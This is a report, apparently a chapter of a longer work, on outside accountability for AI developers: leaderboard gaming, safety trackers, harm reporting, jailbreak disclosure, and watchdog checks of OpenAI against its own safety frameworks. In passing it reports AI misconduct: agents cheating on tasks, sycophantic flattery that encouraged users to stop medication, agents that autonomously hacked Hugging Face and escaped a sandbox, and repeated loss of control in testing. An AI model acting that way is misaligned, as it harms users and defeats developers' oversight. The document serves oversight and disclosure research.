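The most serious criticism of the site came in April 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the scores they wanted. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% combined. In the paper's experiments, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a test built from Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%.

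Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300. After about 1,200 votes each, their scores scatter around 1,300 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect its top score to be about 1,320. If it publishes only that score, the public sees a 20-point advantage that doesn't exist. The expected error would be about 6 points with 2 versions and about 15 points with 10.

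A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, a difference a user would hardly notice. Near the top of a crowded leaderboard, however, 20 points can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues showed how noisy the scores are by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

The site's operators disputed several of the paper's statistics and its simulation of the effect. They replied that private testing was an open policy available to every developer, that they listed only models the developer had released, and that these models went on collecting fresh votes. Fresh votes do reduce the advantage gained by luck. If the lucky version in the example collected another 1,200 votes, its expected excess would fall to 10 points, and after 12,000 more it would be under 2. Choosing between versions can also find one that people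 really prefer. If the 27 versions' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would score about 28 points above average, and about half of that lead would be real.

But fresh votes don't remove the advantage of 27 chances to learn what visitors like. A high position also gets the most attention on launch day, before those votes arrive. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site set a public limit on private versions and forbid developers to withdraw scores. It would be easier still to show beside each score how many versions the developer tested, so that readers could discount the score themselves.

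Developers can also submit a different model from the one they release. When it launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental chat version of its Maverick model had scored 1,417, enough for second place. This was not the version people could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. They changed their policy and published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons. When they tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

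Outsiders held Meta to account in a limited way. People noticed that the downloadable model didn't behave like the one on the leaderboard, and the site had the standing and the data to correct the record. It changed its rules, and Meta's launch claim lost much of its value. But Meta didn't withdraw the model, and the dispute was about whether people liked the model's answers and hardly touched on its safety.

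### Rigged votes and paying customers

A company's supporters or rivals could also try to manipulate the votes. If a model had 10,000 votes and had won half of them, about 300 false wins would raise its rating by 10 points. On a site that showed 100 models equally often, that model would appear in only 2% of comparisons, so casting those 300 votes would require going through about 15,000 comparisons. That would take a bot or a large group, so limits on automated voting matter.

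The false names offer less protection than they seem to. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline simulation of a site without defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. They then worked with the site's developers on protections that made an attack much more expensive. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min and colleagues estimated that a few hundred votes could be enough to raise a chosen model's ranking, partly because votes on comparisons between other models also affect its position.

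Careless votes can distort rankings much as deliberate manipulation does. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* found that if one vote in ten came from people who didn't care or wanted to mislead, a model could move by up to five places. Outsiders can't easily tell how common such votes are, because they see only the part of the voting record that the site releases.

The site raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations based on unpaid volunteers' votes to companies, including the developers it ranks. This gives it a motive to keep those developers happy.

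These voters literally meet the test for a meaningful check, because they change decisions. If a company tests several versions of a model and releases the one voters prefer, their votes determine which model the public gets. But the company asks the question, sees the results in private and is free to ignore them, so the voting is market research. It also pushes developers towards pleasing answers, which are sometimes less safe. A leaderboard would come closer to a check if it asked people to flag answers that could hurt someone and published those results for every version of a model, including results the developer would prefer not to disclose.

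### Professional trackers

Since mid-2026, professional organisations have published rankings aimed more directly at safety. In July the nonprofit FAR.AI launched one that compares how well models' safeguards hold up, and reported a hundredfold gap between them in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Gray Swan's tracker followed on 1 December, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company says it tests each new release and publishes every result. If it does so consistently, it will avoid the selective publication that was a problem at Chatbot Arena.

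The tracker covers questions that a voter couldn't answer. For example, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. Another benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

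Small differences in the cheating scores are unreliable. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Astra's 0.8% is practically the same as the 1.1% scored by GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family. Even Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from always cheating in just two scenarios. The model that scored 62.8% must have cheated in at least 16.

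A tracker tests every model in the same way, which neither a contest nor a vote can guarantee. It can also repeat the tests on the day a new model comes out, without waiting for volunteers. But it covers only what its designers thought to test. Gray Swan also keeps its test items secret so that developers can't train on them, which means readers have to trust a company that sells its services to the developers it ranks. A second tracker with different secret tests offers some reassurance, at least where both measure the same thing and agree. Gray Swan could offer more by letting an outside body inspect a random sample of its test items and the models' answers.

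Gray Swan still uses its public contests to find new attacks for its tests, so the trackers haven't made the crowd redundant. Volunteers who don't want to compete for prizes could test the finished product in their own language and line of work, which the trackers don't do. If a model scores well on a secret benchmark but keeps failing Welsh-speaking nurses, the nurses' saved conversations are evidence the developer and the tracker don't have.

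## Collecting reports of faults and harms from users

A nurse who has saved a chatbot's bad answers still needs somewhere to send them, and someone has to check whether other people have had the same problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting system for this in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report specific bad experiences. An organisation combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves, and acts when the reports show certain patterns. Dai and colleagues know of no such reporting system in mainstream use for AI.

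The idea comes partly from medicine and aviation. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports of health problems after vaccination from patients as well as doctors, and two federal health agencies look for vaccines with unusually many reports of one problem. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. AI red teamers need similar protection, which a safe harbour is meant to provide.

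### Following one report

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his father's blood thinner, and it tells him to double the next dose after a missed tablet. A pharmacist tells him this is dangerous, and the man reports the chatbot's answer to a nonprofit that collects such cases.

The nonprofit needs the conversation, the date, any harm that followed and the exact product he used. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a fault, they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where the person was, since laws differ by location. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms make reports easier to assess but discourage people from sending them.

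Next, the nonprofit looks for duplicates. If the man has also complained on Reddit and a newspaper has picked up his story, it should merge the three accounts, because they describe one event. But if another family got the same advice a week later, it should keep both reports, because it is looking for independent repetition. It can usually tell these cases apart by comparing times, contact details and the text of conversations. Anonymous reports are harder to match, which may be one reason only 3 of the 12 systems allow them.

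A volunteer can then check the report by asking the same product the same question many times. Some harms can't be reproduced this way. For example, a woman may report that a chatbot told her partner for two weeks that he was a "chosen one", but have no copy of the conversations. The nonprofit should keep her report, mark it as unconfirmed, and follow up on a random sample of such reports to estimate how many are accurate.

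Next, software can group written reports by similarity, and a person can read each group and decide what its reports have in common. Dai and several colleagues had earlier studied clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. Together, such comments could reveal, for example, that the tool tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, while a single comment would show only that one note was wrong.

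### When reports add up to an alarm

To decide whether a group of reports is unusually large, the nonprofit can use the proportional reporting ratio from drug safety. This is the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem, divided by the same share for other products. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reports of dangerous medication advice | All other reports | Total | Share about medication |
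|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 | 2% |

reporting ratio = 10% / 2% = 5

A common rule in drug safety is to raise an alarm if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 79.

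The ratio doesn't show how risky chatbot A is. For that, the nonprofit would need:

rate of harm = number of reports / (number of users × share of affected users who report)

If one affected user in a hundred sends a report, the 40 reports represent 4,000 affected users. That is 2,000 per million users if the chatbot has 2 million users, and 100 per million if it has 40 million. An outside group usually knows neither the number of users nor the share who report. The company knows at least how many users it has, and may not need reports. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its own records that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that volunteer reports could not have produced.

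The ratio can also mislead. If a redesign annoyed chatbot A's users and they sent 2,000 extra complaints, medication advice would fall to 1.7% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 0.8, even though just as many people had received dangerous advice. A newspaper story about the advice would raise the ratio, because more of the people affected would think to report it. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the product is worse than others.

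Breaking reports down by type of user can show which groups a harm affects most. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a general problem, and researchers later found from VAERS reports that it mainly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues think analyzing the reports by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner. An AI project could break its reports down by users' language or occupation.

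Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If the nonprofit tested each week's new reports separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Dai and colleagues recommend drawing on sequential tests, which use stricter thresholds to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period below a chosen limit.

### Who acts on the alarm

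A developer that runs its own reporting system knows when it changed the product and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. A hospital that collects reports about software it has bought can warn its staff and press the supplier. An outside nonprofit can't repair anything, so it depends on the press, the courts or a regulator. It may also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

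Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires an answer. Customers get replies, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. Their assessment may be too harsh, since the bureau has said that complaints help it decide which firms to examine. Even so, a system that settles complaints one at a time can easily miss problems they have in common.

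Social media has sometimes served as a rough substitute. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, led it to flatter users and encourage some of them to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on X, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts worked as an informal count. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of chatting. OpenAI did not act as quickly on these reports, though Dai and colleagues concede that the problem was also harder to fix. Still, complaints about a fault that affects few people, or makes a dull post, are unlikely to spread widely enough for a company to notice.

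### Incident databases

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an incident, and the public can read the entries, most of which are news events that involved AI in some way. Entry number 1,075, from 2025, is about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Researchers at MIT add labels to the entries, such as the type of risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI-related headlines from around the world.

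These collections are useful for finding examples, but they can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. More entries could mean more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The man with the blood thinner would be more likely to appear in a database if a newspaper had covered his case. The New Orleans entry is about the police's decision to use the software and has little information on how well it worked. Totals from different databases also aren't comparable, because one may count a single event where another counts several headlines.

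### Official channels

California has the most direct official channel for the public. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, from the state's Office of Emergency Services, links to the portal that SB 53 requires for reports of critical safety incidents. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model.

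Few of the problems that users notice would qualify. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

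The chatbot's advice about blood thinners would probably not count even if the father had died. CalMatters (2025) reported critics' complaints that the law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

A Cal OES official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" either, Mission Local reported. LawAI agreed that three of the four categories didn't apply, but thought the attack might meet parts of the fourth, on deception. A volunteer can hardly explain with confidence why an incident qualifies if lawyers find the definition this difficult.

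The gap has led to political pressure for stronger rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. In November, the Governor of California released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. But the pressure came from an attack that OpenAI had disclosed, and there is no sign that a report from the public contributed.

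Cal OES appears not to have published how many reports the public has sent or what it did with them. From January 2027, the law requires a yearly summary of the incidents the office has reviewed. The office doesn't have to review the public's reports, so the summary may leave many of them out. Ziosi and co-authors treat the sorting of incident information as a design choice California makes in implementing the law, so volunteers could still ask for a published count of public reports, including unread ones.

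In the European Union, the AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks product safety. The authority must take complaints into account. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, only "downstream providers", companies that build someone else's model into their own product, have a formal right to complain about these models, though ordinary users can write to the office. The office also has a market surveillance authority's powers when one company makes both the model and the product, so a complaint about ChatGPT or Gemini as a product might still reach it.

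Volunteers with evidence about a model itself could take that evidence to a company that builds on the model, or to the panel of independent scientists that can formally alert the AI Office to a risk. Neither route helps much with models that developers use only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that Europe's incident reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. There seems to be no EU-wide count of public complaints about general-purpose models.

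New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so its results can't be judged yet.

### Reporting a flaw to the developer

Often only the developer can fix a flaw. Flaw disclosure means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, under agreed rules on timing and publication. In ordinary software security, the finder usually tells the company privately, gives it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated this process since 1988 when a flaw affects several companies.

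In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and many of the same collaborators argued for extending these rules to AI. They called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that protect researchers legally and cover more than security flaws, and a way to send a report to every developer it concerns.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that practice still falls well short of this for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The table shows the main channels they described in August.

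| Channel | What it covers | Who can use it | Conditions and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Similar jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
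| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid | Finders agree the publication date with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
| Google's feedback buttons | Individual bad answers | Any user | No acknowledgement, and nowhere to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Faults in its models | Anyone | No commitment to reply |

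Developers' ordinary security programmes often allow publication more freely, but they mainly cover problems such as stolen data or access to other people's accounts. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from theirs. None of the bounties in the table covers the bad advice about blood thinners, so the man can report it only through a feedback button or a complaint form.

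Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to confidentiality agreements with no end date and to the effect these agreements have on other companies. A jailbreak may work on several developers' models, but someone who finds it and has signed one company's agreement may not be allowed to warn the others.

The developers also grade each jailbreak's severity themselves, often on scales they don't publish, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also stay silent because a written record of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Fear of a lawsuit could explain that, but an understaffed inbox would explain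 it equally well. Both writers have a stake in the question, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the contract terms they quote come from the companies themselves.

Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of attacks. Even if Google is right, the time needed to fix jailbreaks doesn't justify refusing reports of them.

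Their main proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade them on one public scale. It would alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and help the finder publish once the agreed delay had passed. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its flaws, so outsiders could see which developers were ignoring reports.

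FLARE-AI, the tool Longpre and colleagues built, would provide part of this. It asks between six and about 30 questions and accepts reports of both actual harms and faults that haven't hurt anyone yet. It then prepares one report for several developers, databases and security bodies. If a case involves images of child sexual abuse, which may be illegal to possess whatever the motive, the form doesn't accept the material and directs the person to the proper authorities. CERT/CC is one of the bodies that receive reports. Its staff review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

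FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it delivered reports to only a few organisations. No developer has to act on the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit outside pressure for the better terms of Anthropic's relatively open cyber programme, because the programme came after the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities.

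### Machine-written reports

Any open channel can fill up with reports that nobody has checked. AI makes it easy to write a convincing security report, but reading one still takes an expert's time. The small team behind curl, a free program that many other products use to transfer data, had this problem early. In mid-2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% identified a real vulnerability. The team began asking people whether they had used AI, and banned those who sent junk. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports.

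AI has since become much better at finding real flaws, so projects must now also handle many valid reports. The CVE Program assigns public reference numbers to known security flaws. Participants in its July forum said that AI was adding work at every stage from checking to repair (CVE Program, 2026). They advised sorting flaws by how easily an attacker could exploit them, because more flaws don't necessarily mean more risk.

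A project that collects reports of AI faults could have software replay each reported prompt before a person reads the report. It shouldn't reject every report whose fault doesn't recur, though, because a rare fault may take hundreds of runs to reappear.

Accounts of personal harm can't be replayed, and a few fakes can set off an alarm. Suppose chatbot B has 400 reports, of which 8 concern medication, the same 2% share as the other chatbots in the earlier table. If a rival's supporters sent nine invented stories about medication, the topic would make up 17 of 409 reports, and the ratio would rise to 2.1. The chi-squared statistic would be about 7.6, so the reports would meet all three parts of the alarm rule. Requiring a verified account would make this harder but exclude people who need anonymity. The nonprofit could instead ask for contact details in confidence and phone some of the people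 before announcing anything. Picking five of the 17 at random would give it a 99% chance of including at least one fake.

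## Checking developers against what they publish and promise

A watchdog group can also work entirely from documents, without witnesses or access to a model, by comparing what a company promised with what the company later reports having done.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

No American law dealt specifically with developers who rewrote or ignored their own safety policies until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Their report on each new model must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If they redact anything, they must describe what kind of information they removed and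 why, and keep the full text for five years.

California's AI safety law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). For a company that just reaches the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

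### Keeping track of promises

Companies edit and delete web pages, so a group first needs dated copies of every safety policy, model report and legal filing. Software can do most of this. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracking service, stores each version of an OpenAI policy page with the time and a hash, which is a code computed from the text. If anyone alters a single character of the text, the hash changes. In September it detected that OpenAI had replaced a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident with a link to a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The policy itself had not changed, so a person still has to review the edits that software finds and decide which ones matter.

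Next, the group splits each policy into separate commitments and records the exact wording of each, what triggers it, what the company must then do, and what evidence would show that it had done so. Some commitments are much easier to check than others. The first one in the table comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The rest come from the company's older policy on dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

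| What OpenAI promised | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| To put each new model in a risk tier from one to three for four kinds of risk | Whether the tiers appear in the model's report |
| To have safeguards against misalignment when it uses a model with "High" hacking ability internally on a large scale | Only what OpenAI discloses about its internal use and safeguards |
| Not to deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm | Whether OpenAI says it has done so, but rarely whether it is right |
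| To halt development of a model with "Critical" ability until it has specified adequate safeguards | Very little, since development happens in private |

The group then compares the list with each new release. Two people should each mark every promise as kept, broken or impossible to judge before discussing it, for the same reason that reviewers of chatbot answers should work separately.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

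OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's new AI safety law, by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The promise is in a table in the Preparedness Framework that lists the threshold, risk and safeguards for each dangerous ability. If a model has High hacking ability, the table requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, "for large-scale internal deployment". A model that can hack might get around the controls on it while OpenAI's staff are using it. The alleged breach was therefore mainly about OpenAI's internal use of the model, although the public release brought it to light.

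Midas could take most of its evidence from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model. OpenAI wrote that this was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. It also monitored its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time, and conceded that this fell short of what a formal safeguards report on internal deployment would need.

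OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

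The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's risk column, where it helps explain why hacking ability is dangerous. The safeguards column has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the scorecard site AI Lab Watch, interpreted the safeguards as applying to any model with High hacking ability, though it added "probably". That interpretation is useful evidence because it predates the dispute, but "probably" suggests that the text was not perfectly clear even to a careful reader with no stake in this case.

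OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also uncertain. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same report, it wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that CAISI had seen the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage attack test by Irregular, a security company. Midas argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

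Midas has the better argument about the wording, but a court might still accept OpenAI's explanation of what it meant and find that the company didn't break the law.

Johnston returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The hack makes it hard for OpenAI to use the same defence for the newer models involved, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

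### What California has done since

In February, the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. It has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*.

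The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes one allegation that resembles Midas's, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with "its own internal policies". But the title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, and the opening pages focus on the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that Midas's work led to the suit. The state also had information that no reader of public documents could have found. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

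### A simpler allegation

Midas made a second allegation in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reported that the company had published no risk tiers for any of them with GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. This allegation is easier to check than the first because anyone can read the reports for all three releases.

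OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that older policy, which according to Midas includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under a developer's frontier AI framework, so OpenAI needs to explain the omission better than it has. If the state treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

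Having two policies also makes it harder to tell which promises are legally binding. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In July, after OpenAI published the second document, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI says the new document explains how it meets legal requirements, and the older one includes practices that go beyond them. The safeguard at issue in February might now be harder to enforce, even if OpenAI never deletes it. A group tracking promises should record which document contains each promise and what legal status the company gives that document.

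### Scorecards

Scorecards grade several companies at once, but they don't all measure whether companies keep their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%, and many aspects of risk management were missing or too vague. These scores measure what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company could raise its score by promising more without doing any of it.

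The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year, now covering nine companies. In editions up to 2025, the institute's staff gathered evidence and a panel of fewer than ten outside experts gave each company letter grades. The mid-2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, started AI Lab Watch, an even smaller effort, in 2024 and did most of the grading himself.

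Grades also depend on the weights graders choose. Suppose company A scores 60 for openness and 20 for safeguards, while company B scores 20 and 60. If openness counts for 70% of the total and safeguards for 30%, A gets 48 and B gets 32. If the weights are reversed, so are the totals. Graders should therefore publish the separate scores and the weights, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the ranking.

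Frontier Watch, which began recruiting volunteers in 2026, assesses how capable AI has become, not how companies behave. Q16 PBC's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* asks for a small team. Panellists fill in a questionnaire each quarter, which might take a few hours. Scouts look for papers and incidents, and writers turn the panel's views into a report, for an hour or two a week. Panellists can't work for a company that the panel assesses. The organisers planned the first full round for October. A project that tracks developers' promises could divide its work the same way.

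### Whether companies changed anything

The clearest response to a tracker came after Midas noticed, in March 2025, that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them. This was a small correction, and it didn't require Anthropic to change how it builds or releases models.

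Midas's allegation can't have prompted OpenAI's promise to clarify its framework, because the promise appeared in the GPT-5.3-Codex report, which Midas criticised only later. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost. The breach and Astra's abilities explain these changes better than Midas's complaint does. No company seems to have publicly said that a scorecard grade led it to change a policy or delay a release.

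### Why a few people do most of this work

Checking documents takes few resources, and other people can easily repeat it. In February, Midas relied mainly on two public documents and made its case within a week of the release. A saved promise also remains evidence of what the company said at the time, whereas tests of a chatbot may be out of date once the model changes.

The method works badly when a promise is vague. For example, the framework's Critical threshold for hacking requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had reached the Critical level, but acknowledged to Nolan that OpenAI could use this wording to dispute that. SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because a precise promise gives the state something to enforce. Johnston complained that the law requires little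 of companies, which choose their own rules and only have to follow them and be honest about them.

Companies can also rewrite a promise before it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires them to explain material changes but doesn't stop them from weakening a policy. In September OpenAI released Astra and rated it Critical for hacking, a month after news broke that it was rewriting the framework. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI had to halt development only until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Writing a new standard might therefore have been enough to lift the halt. Anyone alleging a breach would need to know which version applied on each date and when OpenAI first concluded that the model was Critical.

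Published documents also leave things out. The section on cyber safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex report summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Such omissions can also hide weaknesses, as METR found when it read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report.

Adding more volunteers wouldn't solve these problems. The February case depended on which column of a table a phrase was in and on a short note deep in a long technical report, so one person who knew both documents was more useful than many who didn't. Less experienced volunteers could still save copies, look for missing sections, check company statements in other languages and make the second, independent judgement on each promise.

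Relying on so few people is risky. If Johnston fell ill or had to spend months on a legal dispute (OpenAI served a subpoena on Midas in 2025), much of this scrutiny could stop. Watchdogs can reduce the risk by publishing their archives and lists of commitments in a form another group can take over. They could also train a second person to follow each company, which would cost far less than recruiting a crowd.

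## Getting a public authority to act on the findings

The Midas Project could identify the promise it thought OpenAI had broken, but only California's Attorney General could sue over it. Volunteers who monitor pollution have depended on officials in the same way for decades, so their experience is a good guide to when public bodies use volunteers' evidence.

### How rarely regulators use volunteers' data

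In 2018 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed the agency's staff about citizen science. Staff reported using it to engage the public (27%) and for research (23%), but few reported using it for regulatory decisions (1%) or enforcement (1%).

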